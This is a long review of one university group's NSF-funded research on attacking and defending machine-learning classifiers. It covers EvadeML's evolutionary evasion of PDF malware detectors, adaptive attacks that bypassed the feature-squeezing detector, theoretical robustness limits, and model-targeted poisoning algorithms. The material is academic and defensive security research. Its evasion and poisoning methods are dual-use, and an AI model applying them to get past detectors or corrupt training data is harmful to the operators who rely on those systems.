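# National Science Foundation grants for David Evans's research on attacks and privacy in machine learning

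## The grants: amounts, roles and what they paid for

David Evans has been a professor of computer science at the University of Virginia since 1999. His research group studies the security and privacy of machine learning, which builds predictive models from example data instead of hand-written rules. According to his home page, the group's money comes mainly from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Three NSF awards, which began in 2016, 2017 and 2018, concern attacks on machine learning and the privacy of the data that goes into it.

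All three grants belong to Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC), NSF's programme for research on computer security and privacy. In 2018 the programme funded more than 225 new projects in 32 states, totalling $78.2 million, according to UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. It centres on computer science but also involves NSF's directorates for engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences, the social sciences, and education.

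Most of the research concerns a few kinds of attack. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself. For example, a malware author might keep editing a malicious file until a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) labels it harmless. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker controls a small part of the training data and uses it to spoil the resulting model. The University of Virginia gives the example of a spam filter that learns to accept the attacker's messages. Membership inference is an attack on privacy in which the attacker works out from a model whether a particular record was in its training data. If a hospital trained the model only on cancer patients, knowing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

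### Three awards

| Project | Award number | Dates | Amount | Evans's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic Techniques for Evaluating and Hardening Machine Learning Classifiers in the Presence of Adversaries | 1619098 | September 2016 to August 2019 | $494,884 | Co-PI |
| Multi-Party High-dimensional Machine Learning with Privacy | 1717950 | September 2017 to August 2020 | Not established; probably no more than $500,000 | Not established |
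| End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems (Virginia's part of a centre) | 1804603 | October 2018 to September 2023, as scheduled | Not established | The centre's only named investigator at Virginia |

The 2016 award paid for work on evasion. Classifiers had shown promise at spotting malware and network intrusions, but standard learning algorithms do not account for an adversary trying to fool them. According to the summary in Grantome, an index of US research grants, the project had two tasks. The first was to build a tool to measure how well a classifier would withstand evasion. The tool would use simulated evolution, generating variants of a malicious input, keeping those that come closest to fooling the classifier, and varying them again. The second task was to harden classifiers, partly by adding randomness to the model and partly by co-evolution, in which attacks and classifier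 improve against each other. The group's EvadeML attacks and feature-squeezing defence are part of this line of work.

Yanjun Qi, a colleague of Evans's at Virginia, led this project as principal investigator (PI). Evans and Westley Weimer were co-PIs, who share responsibility for the award. Qi's page for the project is the only source for these roles, as Grantome's copy of the NSF entry does not name the investigators, but a PI has little reason to get them wrong.

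The 2017 award funded research on learning from data that several owners hold but will not share with each other. For example, ten hospitals together might find a medical correlation that none could find alone, but privacy rules stop them from pooling their records. Under the plan, each party would train a model on its own data, and the group would then combine the models through secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets parties who don't trust each other compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. Differential privacy would also protect individuals. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change a computation's output, usually by adding random noise.

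The *SaTC* page for this project on CPS-VO, a website where NSF-funded researchers post project details, gives the dates and aims but not the amount or the investigators' names. NSF classed the project as "Small", and the SaTC call for the following round capped Small projects at $500,000 and three years. The 2016 award, also Small, was for $494,884. If the cap was the same in 2017, this award was worth at most $500,000.

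The 2018 award is Virginia's share of the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning (CTML), a project of six universities. The centre had three directions of research:

- defending trained models against adversarial inputs, with formal measures of robustness and a better grasp of what attacks cost;
- measuring and resisting attacks that corrupt training data;
- the wider security problems of advanced machine learning, such as models that generate fake content, and the theft of a model by someone who can only send it queries.

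The centre's plan lists "inference attacks" as a class, meaning attacks made at inference time, when a finished model is in use. These are evasion attacks and are unrelated to membership inference.

CPS-VO's *SaTC* page for Virginia's part of the centre lists an end date of 30 September 2023 but no amount. The date may not be final, because NSF extended another award in the same centre by two years and could have done the same for Virginia's.

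### Why the centre's $10 million is not Evans's grant

In a collaborative award, several universities propose one project together and NSF makes a separate award to each. The awards share a title and abstract, but each has its own number and budget. The CTML project therefore appears more than once under the same title in CPS-VO's *Frontier* listing. Each university also runs its own part of the project. For example, Kamalika Chaudhuri led the share at the University of California San Diego.

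The $10 million reported in headlines was for the whole Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. Penn State announced a five-year grant of $9.98 million in the name of Patrick McDaniel, the centre's director, and listed Evans as one of six other investigators at Stanford, San Diego, Virginia, Wisconsin and Berkeley. UC San Diego's *$10M grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2018) rounded the sum up. NSF's call for proposals supports this reading, since it allowed a total budget of between $5 million and $10 million for a "Frontier" project, the largest class.

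Only a rough estimate of Virginia's share is possible. Penn State's *SaTC* project record lists $4,971,520 from NSF for the lead university. If that was the lead's entire share, about $5 million of the $10 million grant remained for the other five universities, or $1 million each if split evenly. Nothing shows that the split was even, but crediting Evans with the full $10 million would probably overstate his funding by roughly a factor of ten.

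Grantome lists the lead's Penn State award, number 1805310, at $2,954,421, while the university lists it at $4,971,520. Grantome's entry is for fiscal year 2018, so the smaller figure is most likely a first instalment. The lead then moved to the University of Wisconsin, which received a new award, number 2343611, worth $3,366,846. HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants, dates that award from October 2022, a year before the end date in Penn State's record.

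Neither record shows whether the two sums overlap. If they are wholly separate, the two lead awards total $8.34 million, which leaves only $1.64 million of the original $9.98 million for five universities over five years. If Wisconsin's award is simply Penn State's unspent money under a new number, Penn State spent only $1.6 million in the centre's first four years, which also looks low for the university in charge. A partial transfer, or some new money from NSF, would fit better than either extreme. Without NSF's payment history, the two figures cannot safely be added together.

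It is also a little unclear whether the centre has closed. NSF extended Wisconsin's award from September 2024 to 30 September 2026, so the centre's last known funding has run out unless NSF granted another extension. HigherGov marks the award as ongoing, but it last updated the entry in April 2025. Evans's home page, which covers teaching in autumn 2026, still describes the group as part of the centre, though that description may be out of date.

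### Matching papers to awards

NSF runs a public repository of papers from the research it funds, searchable by award number. Papers also acknowledge their funding, and on the 2016 project's page Qi gives the exact sentence for authors to use, including the grant number. Without one of these two records, linking a paper to an award is guesswork, even if the subject fits.

NSF lists eight papers under Virginia's Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning (CTML) award. Of the six with abstracts, four deal with robustness to adversarial inputs and its limits, and two with poisoning. None of the six deals with fake content or model theft, so Virginia appears to have worked on two of the centre's three directions. According to CTML's summary slide, the whole centre produced more than 50 publications, presumably most of them from the other campuses.

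NSF lists five papers for the 2017 award. Two present methods for learning with differential privacy, as proposed. The other three measure how much trained models leak about their data, which the project summary did not mention. An account by Bargav Jayaraman, a doctoral student in the group, helps explain the shift. He told the University of Virginia that he came there from secure computation and found that attackers can still extract sensitive data when the computation itself is secure. Even if a perfect protocol protects the hospitals' records while they train the joint model, the finished model can still reveal information about those records.

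The method has gaps, partly because the repository is incomplete. It lists *Improved Estimation of Concentration*, a 2021 paper by Jack Prescott, Xiao Zhang and Evans, under Virginia's CTML award, but it does not have *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, the 2019 paper from the same group that the later one builds on. The earlier paper may well acknowledge the award, so a reader has to check both the repository and the papers. A grant number also doesn't show how much of the work the award paid for. Authors can thank several funders in one sentence, and an award that paid for three years of a student's time looks the same as one that paid for a conference trip. Neither the repository nor the acknowledgments can show whether the research would have happened without the money.

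### Students, teaching and outreach

Much of any university research grant pays for people, especially doctoral students. The UVA Security Research Group's list of graduates does not link students to awards, but five theses closely match the awards' subjects.

Evans and Qi jointly supervised Weilin Xu, who finished in May 2019, shortly before the 2016 award ended, with a thesis on using domain knowledge to make models more robust. Xu went to Intel to work on adversarial machine learning. Zhang wrote about intrinsic robustness, the highest robustness that any classifier of a given kind could reach on a given set of data, and now has a tenure-track post at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. Fnu Suya wrote about the limits of poisoning attacks. Suya took a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Maryland, according to the UVA Security Research Group's *University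 of Wisconsin Talk* page, and is now an assistant professor at the University of Tennessee. Jayaraman and Anshuman Suri wrote the two privacy theses, finishing in December 2022 and May 2024 respectively. Jayaraman joined Meta's AI laboratory, and Suri became a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern University. Josephine Lamp and Hannah Cyberey also graduated in these years, but their theses on clinical decision support and on auditing language models are further from the aims of the three awards.

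Undergraduates also did some of the research. *The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a poster by McDaniel, Hasan and colleagues (2022) for a meeting of SaTC investigators, reports that the centre had taken on eight undergraduates at Virginia and five at Penn State by June 2022. Prescott is the clearest example of an undergraduate whose work the records tie to the award. He co-wrote the concentration paper and received his bachelor's degree the year it appeared. Others in the group went on to doctorates in the same field, including Evan Rose, who worked on poisoning and went to Northeastern, and Tingwei Zhang, who worked on attacks against models whose internals the attacker cannot see and went to Cornell.

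The centre kept its educational promises unevenly. It initially planned a summer school on trustworthy machine learning for students from underrepresented groups, a massive open online course, an annual conference, and webinars for high-school students. UC San Diego reported in 2018 that the summer school and webinars were under way. Four years later, McDaniel and colleagues listed a week of training for middle- and high-school teachers in 2019, work with the school programmes Girls Who Code and AI4ALL, continuing summer camps at all the universities, and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning due in 2023, the centre's fifth year.

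The online course is not on that list. Its absence from one poster does not prove that it never ran, but an account of outreach would probably include a course open to the whole world. Evans does have two large online courses with Udacity, one on building a search engine and one on applied cryptography. They are easy to mistake for the missing course, but neither is connected to the centre.

Some of the group's other teaching is close in subject to the awards, but no record connects it to them. Evans gave three two-hour lectures on trustworthy machine learning at an international security school in Bertinoro, Italy, and posted the slides for anyone to use, according to UVA Security Research Group's *Codaspy 2021 Keynote* page. He also helped run a cybersecurity camp for 25 high-school teachers in the summer of 2018. According to the group's news from that year, the camp took place a few months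 before NSF announced the centre, so it cannot be among the centre's results. The 2017 award included a promise of open course materials that would combine privacy and machine learning. Evans puts all his teaching materials online, so it is hard to tell which of them, if any, fulfilled that promise.

### The programme and the group since 2025

SaTC continues under a new name. According to Granted AI, a commercial funding database, in an entry marked as possibly out of date, NSF's call 25-515 is for "Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace" (SaTC 2.0) and covers machine learning among other subjects. NSF has archived the separate call for centre-size projects, NSF 21-597.

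The group has also joined a second large NSF project, the AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation (ACTION), which aims to change how operators protect critical systems against sophisticated attacks. The University of California Santa Barbara leads it, and the UVA Security Research Group's page, *Security and Privacy Research at the University of Virginia*, lists ten other partners, including Purdue, Berkeley and Georgia Tech. ACTION is separate from all three SaTC grants, so a recent paper from Evans's group may have received its NSF funding from ACTION and none from SaTC. Only the paper's acknowledgements or the repository can show which award paid for it.

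## Experiments on evading and defending classifiers

By 2015 several malware classifiers had scored above 99% on test data. Such scores can mislead, because most of the malware in a test set was not written to evade the classifier being tested. Evans's group built a tool that imitates an attacker trying to evade a particular classifier, and then a defence for image classifiers, which other researchers broke within months.

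### EvadeML

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) introduced EvadeML, which tests a classifier by using simulated evolution to search for malicious files that get past it. The classifier scores how malicious each variant of the starting file looks, and a sandbox (an isolated virtual machine) opens the variant to check whether it still behaves as the original did. EvadeML drops variants that no longer work, and stops when it finds one that the classifier accepts as benign and the sandbox confirms is still malicious.

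Without the sandbox, the search could evade the classifier just by breaking the malware. Some earlier studies had altered only the list of features that a classifier reads, without producing a working file.

The group tested two classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. The first was another team's re-implementation of PDFrate, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The second was Hidost, a support vector machine, which separates malicious from benign files with a single boundary. Hidost's designers wanted it to resist evasion. They had reported that under the strongest attack they could think of, the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 in 5,000.

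For each classifier, EvadeML found evasive versions of all 500 malicious files it started with. On one desktop computer, this took less than six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost. Xu and colleagues attributed the result to the classifiers' reliance on traits that malicious files in the training data happened to share, which an attacker can change without disrupting the malware. Hidost's design did make it more resistant to files developed against the other classifier. Files developed against PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two of the 500 starting files, while files developed against Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388.

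EvadeML's 100% evasion rate is for 500 files from an archive of 10,980. Most of the others were excluded because they showed no network activity in the sandbox. A file also had to be detected by both classifiers to count. PDFrate detected 1,378 of the 1,384 usable files, but Hidost detected only 502, so it missed most of them even before EvadeML was used. I see no reason why this selection would make evasion easier, but the result covers only a narrow subset of malware.

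The attacker's task in the experiment was also fairly easy, because the attacker saw the classifier's exact score for every variant and could try as often as it liked without the operator reacting. The group conceded that hiding the scores might make the search infeasible.

### What the 2016 award added

Award 1619098 began in September 2016, too late to have funded EvadeML. The group released the EvadeML paper in December 2015, according to its post *Evading Machine Learning Classifiers* (2015), and presented it in February 2016. The paper's acknowledgements list the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and NSF without an award number, so the NSF money presumably came from an earlier grant.

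EvadeML looks more like groundwork for the award than a result of it. The funded project's first task was to build an evolutionary tool of this kind, and Weimer, later a co-PI, had already helped with the EvadeML experiments. The award clearly added work on defence. The feature-squeezing paper acknowledges the award by number, along with support from Intel and cloud-computing credits from Amazon and Microsoft. The same project produced EvadeML-Zoo, an open-source collection of the models, attacks and defences from the feature-squeezing experiments.

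### Feature squeezing

An image usually contains far more detail than anyone needs to recognise what is in it. The surplus gives an attacker room to make changes that people won't notice but that alter a classifier's answer. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed to detect such changes by removing some of the detail and seeing whether the answer moves. They presented the final version at a security conference in February 2018. The detector works as follows:

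1. The classifier looks at the original image and gives a probability for each class.
2. The detector makes simplified copies of the image. One copy has fewer colours, so that a greyscale digit with 256 possible shades becomes pure black and white. Another is smoother, with each pixel replaced by the median of a small window of pixels.
3. The same classifier looks at each copy.
4. For each copy, the detector adds up the differences between the new probabilities and the original ones. This sum is the L1 distance, and it runs from 0 to 2.
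5. If the largest distance exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the image as adversarial.

Suppose a two-class classifier outputs (0.9, 0.1) for an image and (0.2, 0.8) for its simplified copy. The L1 distance between the outputs is |0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8| = 1.4, which is large given that the two images look much the same to a person. If the output for the copy had been (0.8, 0.2), the distance would have been 0.2.

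The detector needs more than one kind of copy because attacks alter images in different ways. Reducing the colours undoes small changes spread over many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few pixels. For colour photographs, the group added a third method, which averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only legitimate images. They chose a value that no more than 5% of the legitimate images in one half of their data exceeded, and measured performance on the other half. The detector is easier to set up because the defender doesn't need examples of attacks. But they used attacks to choose the best combination of simplifications, so the results aren't fully independent of the attacks in the test.

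The group tested the detector on three standard image datasets, against up to eleven versions of known attacks. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

| Images | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | Legitimate images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

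The example score of 1.4 would trigger an alarm at any of these thresholds. A score of 0.2 would do so only on MNIST, where simplifying a legitimate digit barely changes the prediction.

The detection rates behind these averages varied widely by attack. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught at least 98% of the examples from each version of the Carlini–Wagner attacks, then the strongest known, but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest. Six of the eleven attack versions were Carlini–Wagner attacks, so the 84.53% average could have been much lower with a different mix.

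False alarms are also a problem. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, the CIFAR-10 detector would flag about 49 legitimate images for every attack it received. Setting the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the detector miss many more attacks. In a comparison with MagNet, a rival detector, the group cut false positives to 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. Feature squeezing then caught 79% of successful attacks on MNIST and 62% on CIFAR-10, while MagNet caught 96% and 50%.

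### Attackers who know about the defence

All of those figures are for a static attacker, who doesn't know the detector is there. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and looks for an image that both fools the classifier and keeps the L1 distance low.

In May 2017 the group's note *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. The next month, He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an early version of the combined detector with full knowledge of how it worked. They sampled 100 images from each dataset and kept those the classifier got right. For every one, they found an altered version that fooled the classifier and escaped detection. On CIFAR-10 the altered images had an average L1 score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, which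 made them look more legitimate by the detector's measure.

The defence did force attackers to make bigger changes. The average change, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values, rose from 1.38 without a defence to 4.76 with the combined detector on MNIST, and from 0.214 to 0.601 on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues still considered these changes very small. They were testing whether several weak defences combine into a strong one, and two other combinations also failed. In the slightly more cautious workshop version of their paper, they concluded that combining defences does not always help, and left open that someone might find a combination that works.

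The Virginia group used the attack code to test its own final detector, which had a much lower threshold. The attack succeeded on 68% of MNIST images when any wrong label counted as success, 44% when the attacker wanted the next digit up, and 24% when the attacker wanted the class the model rated least likely. These rates are lower than the earlier 100%, but the detector is still hardly secure against a knowledgeable attacker.

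Xu and colleagues objected that the attack could change pixels without limit, and that many of the resulting images were unrecognisable or plainly suspicious. When they capped the change to any pixel at 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack's success rate fell to 1% for the easiest goal and to zero for the other two. This is the best evidence in the detector's favour, but I wouldn't put much weight on it, because the group seems to have clipped changes from an attack that was not designed to stay within the cap. An attack designed for the cap might have done much better.

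They also tried making the black-and-white cutoff random, so that an attacker couldn't predict it. The attacks' success rates fell to 17%, 16% and 8%. When the attacker prepared for several cutoffs at once, the rates rose to 47%, 35% and 29%. The 29% is higher than the 24% with a fixed cutoff, although the attacker had to distort the images more. All of these adaptive tests used only MNIST, because the group lacked a suitable implementation of the third simplification method used on colour photographs.

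A simpler attack weakened the original claims more. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) strengthened existing attacks and tested them using the same models and thresholds as the Virginia group. Counting any wrong answer as a success, a Carlini–Wagner attack evaded the MNIST detector 0% of the time at the setting from the original experiments and 87% of the time at a stronger setting. On CIFAR-10, the strongest settings reached 100%.

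The objection about unrecognisable images is partly valid for MNIST, where the successful attacks changed some pixels almost completely. It doesn't account for the failure of the CIFAR-10 detector, which one attack beat every time even though the largest change to any pixel averaged only about 0.07. The high detection rates therefore depended on the strength of the attack as well as on the attacker's ignorance of the defence.

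### What experiments like these can establish

EvadeML can show that Hidost is vulnerable to evasion by finding a working malicious file that Hidost classifies as harmless. A failed attack does much less to show that a classifier resists evasion, since a better attack may exist. The group acknowledged that a skilled person could still evade a classifier that withstood EvadeML. No number of failed attacks can prove a defence safe or show whether robust classifiers can exist.

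The better an attack is, the more we learn when it fails, and the group later examined how researchers judge the quality of attacks. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, in which the attacker cannot see inside the model. It sorted them by whether the attacker can query the model, how much detail the model returns, and how much relevant data the attacker starts with.

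Many of the published comparisons were unfair. In one case, a new attack had the help of four substitute models, while the older attack it was reported to beat had none. When Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same help, it needed an average of 117 queries, compared with 1,242 for the new attack, and succeeded slightly more often.

Researchers also tended to stop attacks too soon, often running every attack for the same small number of steps, although a real attacker cares about time and results. When the reviewers let one attack run longer, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. Easy tests also make it hard to tell which attack is best, because almost every attack succeeds almost every time. Against a model trained to resist attack, the gap between the best and worst attacks was about 30 percentage points. The review recommends running attacks until they stop improving,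 comparing them by running time, and including hard targets.

The original feature-squeezing experiments tested attacks at fixed settings, and Sharma and Chen bypassed the defense just by raising those settings. EvadeML's perfect success rate applies to an attacker who sees the classifier's exact scores and has unlimited tries. Neither result measures the failure rate of a deployed system, where the operator may hide scores or block a suspicious user.

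As its authors acknowledge, the review covers only image classifiers, and there is little evidence that its rankings would carry over to fields such as malware detection. It credits Virginia's CTML award, the ACTION institute and two other NSF awards, so only part of the work can be attributed to the centre.

### Later use

Other researchers used EvadeML as a benchmark. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) tested a new attack on the same 500 files and two classifiers. The attack was designed to work without the numerical scores that EvadeML relied on, so hiding the scores may protect classifiers less than the Virginia group had hoped.

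Later assessments of feature squeezing were more mixed. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) described it as powerful against static attackers, but noted that its inventors did not consider squeezing alone a reliable defence. *ATHENA* (2020) used a similar idea on a larger scale, training a separate classifier for each of many image transformations and combining their outputs. Its experiments suggested that two or three transformations, the number used in the Virginia detectors, are rarely enough against every kind of attack.

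The broader lesson has held up better than the detector. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) all reported that defences which looked strong against fixed attacks often failed once attackers adapted to them.

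## Theory and data on the limits of robustness

When attackers keep breaking defences, as they did with feature squeezing, either the defences are poor or robust defence is impossible. Several theoretical papers from 2018 and 2019 pointed to the second explanation by proving that, for certain idealised kinds of data, any classifier with a noticeable error rate must have adversarial examples very close to almost every input. Most of Virginia's work under the CTML award is about whether those proofs carry over to real images. The rest is about how much harm the best possible poisoning attack can do.

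### Concentration of measure

The proofs rely on a property called concentration of measure. Suppose a classifier gets a set of inputs wrong, and a random input falls in that error set with probability α. An attacker who can move an input by a distance of up to ε will succeed whenever the input starts in the error set or within ε of it. The attacker's success rate, or adversarial risk, is the probability of this enlarged set. If the enlarged set contains nearly all inputs, whatever the shape of the error set, then no classifier with that error rate can be robust.

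For a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction) and ordinary straight-line distance, mathematicians found the smallest possible answer in the 1970s:

least adversarial risk = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable falls below z. The error set that achieves this minimum is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. With α = 0.05, the boundary lies 1.645 standard deviations from the centre. An attacker with ε = 1 in effect moves the boundary to 0.645, and about 26% of inputs lie beyond it. So a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time can be at most about 74% accurate under attack.

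With ε = 3, the lowest possible adversarial risk rises to 91%. A typical Gaussian input in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, has a length of about 28, so an attacker could beat even the best such classifier nine times in ten by changing inputs by about a tenth of their length.

Intrinsic robustness is 1 minus the lowest achievable adversarial risk. Images don't follow a Gaussian distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution they do follow, so the Virginia group had to estimate it.

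### Four estimates for images

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, used samples of real images. They couldn't check every error set, so they searched only those with simple shapes. For attacks that may change each pixel by up to ε, they grouped the most tightly packed images into clusters, put a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. This keeps the error set away from crowded regions, where even a thin border would include many images. They proved that the best answer within this family of shapes approaches the true value as the numbers of boxes and images grow together, but the proof doesn't guarantee that their search finds it.

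They compared the estimates with the best classifiers of the time, which other researchers had trained on adversarial examples. On MNIST digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the best classifier had an adversarial risk of 10.70%, compared with an estimated minimum of 8.28%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 8/255, the risk was 52.96% and the estimated minimum was 29.21%. Digit classifiers seemed to be near their limit, while photograph classifiers were far from it. The paper's acknowledgements list the CTML award, another NSF grant, and support from Baidu, Intel and Amazon.

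In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) instead assumed that images come from a conditional generative model, a neural network that turns random Gaussian vectors into pictures of a chosen class. The Gaussian formula applies to the vectors, so they only had to estimate how far a picture can move when its vector moves by one unit. For pictures of jeeps, that distance was about 14.5. An attacker who may change the picture by a distance of 2 is therefore guaranteed a step of only about 0.14 among the vectors, which barely enlarges the error set.

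The researchers also trained classifiers on generated images, so that they could compare the limit with the classifiers' accuracy on the same data. On ten classes of generated photographs, with ε = 2, the limit on accuracy under attack was 81.8%, and the best classifier reached 49.1%. On generated digits, the figures were 97.8% and 83.5%. Both gaps widened at ε = 3.

A high limit doesn't show that any classifier can get near it, so Zhang and colleagues also tested their classifiers against only those adversarial examples that the generator could produce. In theory, the resulting accuracy cannot exceed the true limit. This accuracy was much closer to the limit than ordinary robustness was, especially for the photographs. But the measurement depends on an attack that is hard to run well, and a weak attack would make the classifiers look more robust than they are.

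Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, returned to samples of real images and replaced the boxes with half-spaces. Half-spaces are the best error sets for Gaussian data, and the distance from an image to a flat boundary has an exact formula. The method searches for a direction in which the images vary widely and places the boundary so that it cuts off a share α of them. On artificial Gaussian data, where the true value was 25.95%, the new method gave 26.37% and the 2019 method gave 89.75%.

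The estimates for real images also fell a lot. On CIFAR-10, with an error rate of 5% and changes of up to 8/255, the estimated least adversarial risk fell from 18.1% to 6.3%. That puts intrinsic robustness at about 93.7%, while a classifier with 5% error could reach at most 95% even without an attacker. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, the estimate fell from 7.2% to 1.8%, so the earlier sign that digit classifiers were near their limit probably came from a weak search. The trained CIFAR-10 classifier from the 2019 comparison had an adversarial risk of 53%, far above 6.3%, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because that classifier was wrong on 12.7% of images before any attack.

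One such error set is the darkest 5% of images, which form a half-space. A classifier that misclassified all of these images and no others would be hard to attack, because a change of 8/255 per pixel shifts an image's average brightness by only 3% of the full range. However, no sensible training method would produce that classifier.

In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) raised essentially this objection to the group's earlier work. Concentration does not depend on how inputs are labeled. With two Gaussian clusters, one per class, the error set that is hardest to attack lies far from the boundary between the classes, where even a simple rule gets the answer right. Real classifiers instead make their mistakes on ambiguous inputs.

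Zhang and Evans measured ambiguity using CIFAR-10H, which records how several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's label uncertainty is 1, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the largest share who chose any one other label. If 90% of people call an official cat a cat and 10% call it a dog, the score is 1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.2. A score of 2 means that everyone chose the same unofficial label. The images that the best robust classifiers got wrong averaged between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all images. They then searched only for error sets that averaged at least 0.17.

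For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 and an error rate of about 8%, accounting for ambiguous labels lowered the estimated limit from 90% to 82%. The best trained model at the time reached 66%, so ambiguous labels explain about a third of the gap between that model and the original limit. The effect depends heavily on the setting. With an error rate of 5%, the limit fell only from 92.4% to 91.0%.

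The 82% figure also isn't a strict upper limit. It applies only to classifiers whose mistakes are at least as ambiguous as those of the 2021 models, and the search may have missed a better error set, as the 2019 search did.

The finding had a modest practical use. When Zhang and Evans let one robust classifier abstain on the 2% of images with the most uncertain labels, its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. A perfect choice of which 2% to skip would have raised it to 60.7%. A deployed system would need a way to estimate label uncertainty, since most datasets record only one label per image. An automatic method for finding label errors matched the human judgements poorly.

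### Why concentration is not the explanation

In most of these comparisons, the best trained classifiers are much less robust than the limit set by concentration allows. The Virginia researchers therefore concluded that concentration is not the main cause of the weakness, at least for these image sets. They did not determine whether better training could close the gap or whether something else prevents it.

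I find the negative conclusion convincing. The searches on real images only have to find one error set with a thin border, and, apart from sampling error, a better search can only raise the limit. The inference from this limit to a robust classifier is much weaker. Prescott and colleagues build their ideal classifier by assigning the true label everywhere outside the error set and a wrong label inside it. This requires already knowing all the true labels, and they acknowledge that such a classifier may not be learnable.

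The estimates also assume that every image has one correct label, which conflicts with the evidence that some images are ambiguous. They count only changes below a fixed size, while a real attacker might rotate an image or replace the background. The data are small pictures of digits, clothes, house numbers and everyday objects. The results don't directly apply to malware, where pixel distance is meaningless and the attacker must keep the file working.

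### Poisoning towards a chosen model

The poisoning work also looks for limits, but here the attacker changes the training data. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, split the attack into two parts. The attacker first chooses a target model that misbehaves in the desired way, then adds training examples until the victim's model comes close to it. The second part works as follows:

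1. Train a model on the clean data plus any poisoned examples so far.
2. Find the example on which this model's loss (its numerical penalty for a bad prediction) exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
3. Add that example to the training data and repeat.

Each new example counts against the current model more than against the target, so retraining tends to move the model towards the target.

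The proof covers convex models, such as support vector machines and logistic regression, for which any local minimum of the training loss is also the global minimum. After T poisoned examples, the attack has produced a model whose loss on any input exceeds the target model's by at most (R(T) + K)/(γT). K and γ are constants for a given target, and under standard conditions R(T) grows no faster than log T. K is smaller when the target fits the clean data well, so such targets are easier to reach.

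The paper's abstract gives a slower rate, with the distance shrinking as one over the square root of the number of points, so four times the points would halve the distance. Under the theorem's rate, going from 1,000 points to 4,000 would cut the guaranteed distance to less than a third of its original value.

Suya and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of poisoning points that any attack needs. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the poisoning points must offset the target model's higher loss on the clean data. If the target's total loss on that data is 100 higher than another model's, and each poisoning point can narrow that gap by at most 2, the attacker needs at least 50 points, ignoring a correction for model complexity.

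In the experiments, the attack came closest to this bound on Adult, a census dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000. It used 1,866 points to make a support vector machine label one group of low earners as high earners, compared with a bound of 1,667. On photographs of dogs and fish, it used roughly twice the bound, so a more efficient attack may exist. Against logistic regression, it also did much better than the best earlier attack of its kind. It cut the model's accuracy on one group in Adult to 0.5%, while the earlier attack left it at 95.8%.

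These results assume a worst case in which the attacker knows all the training data and can add any example with any label, and the victim has no defence. The attacks also add many examples. The 1,866 points equal about 12% of the clean Adult training set, and the most ambitious attack on MNIST digits added almost half as many examples as the clean set has.

### Data that resist poisoning

The model-targeted attack then became one of the tools for a broader question. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran it alongside three other leading attacks that aim to raise a linear model's overall error. Each attack could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. On any one dataset the attacks did about equally well, but the damage differed enormously between datasets. These are the results for the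 strongest attack on a support vector machine:

| Task | Error before attack | Increase in error (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ poison range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (income) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
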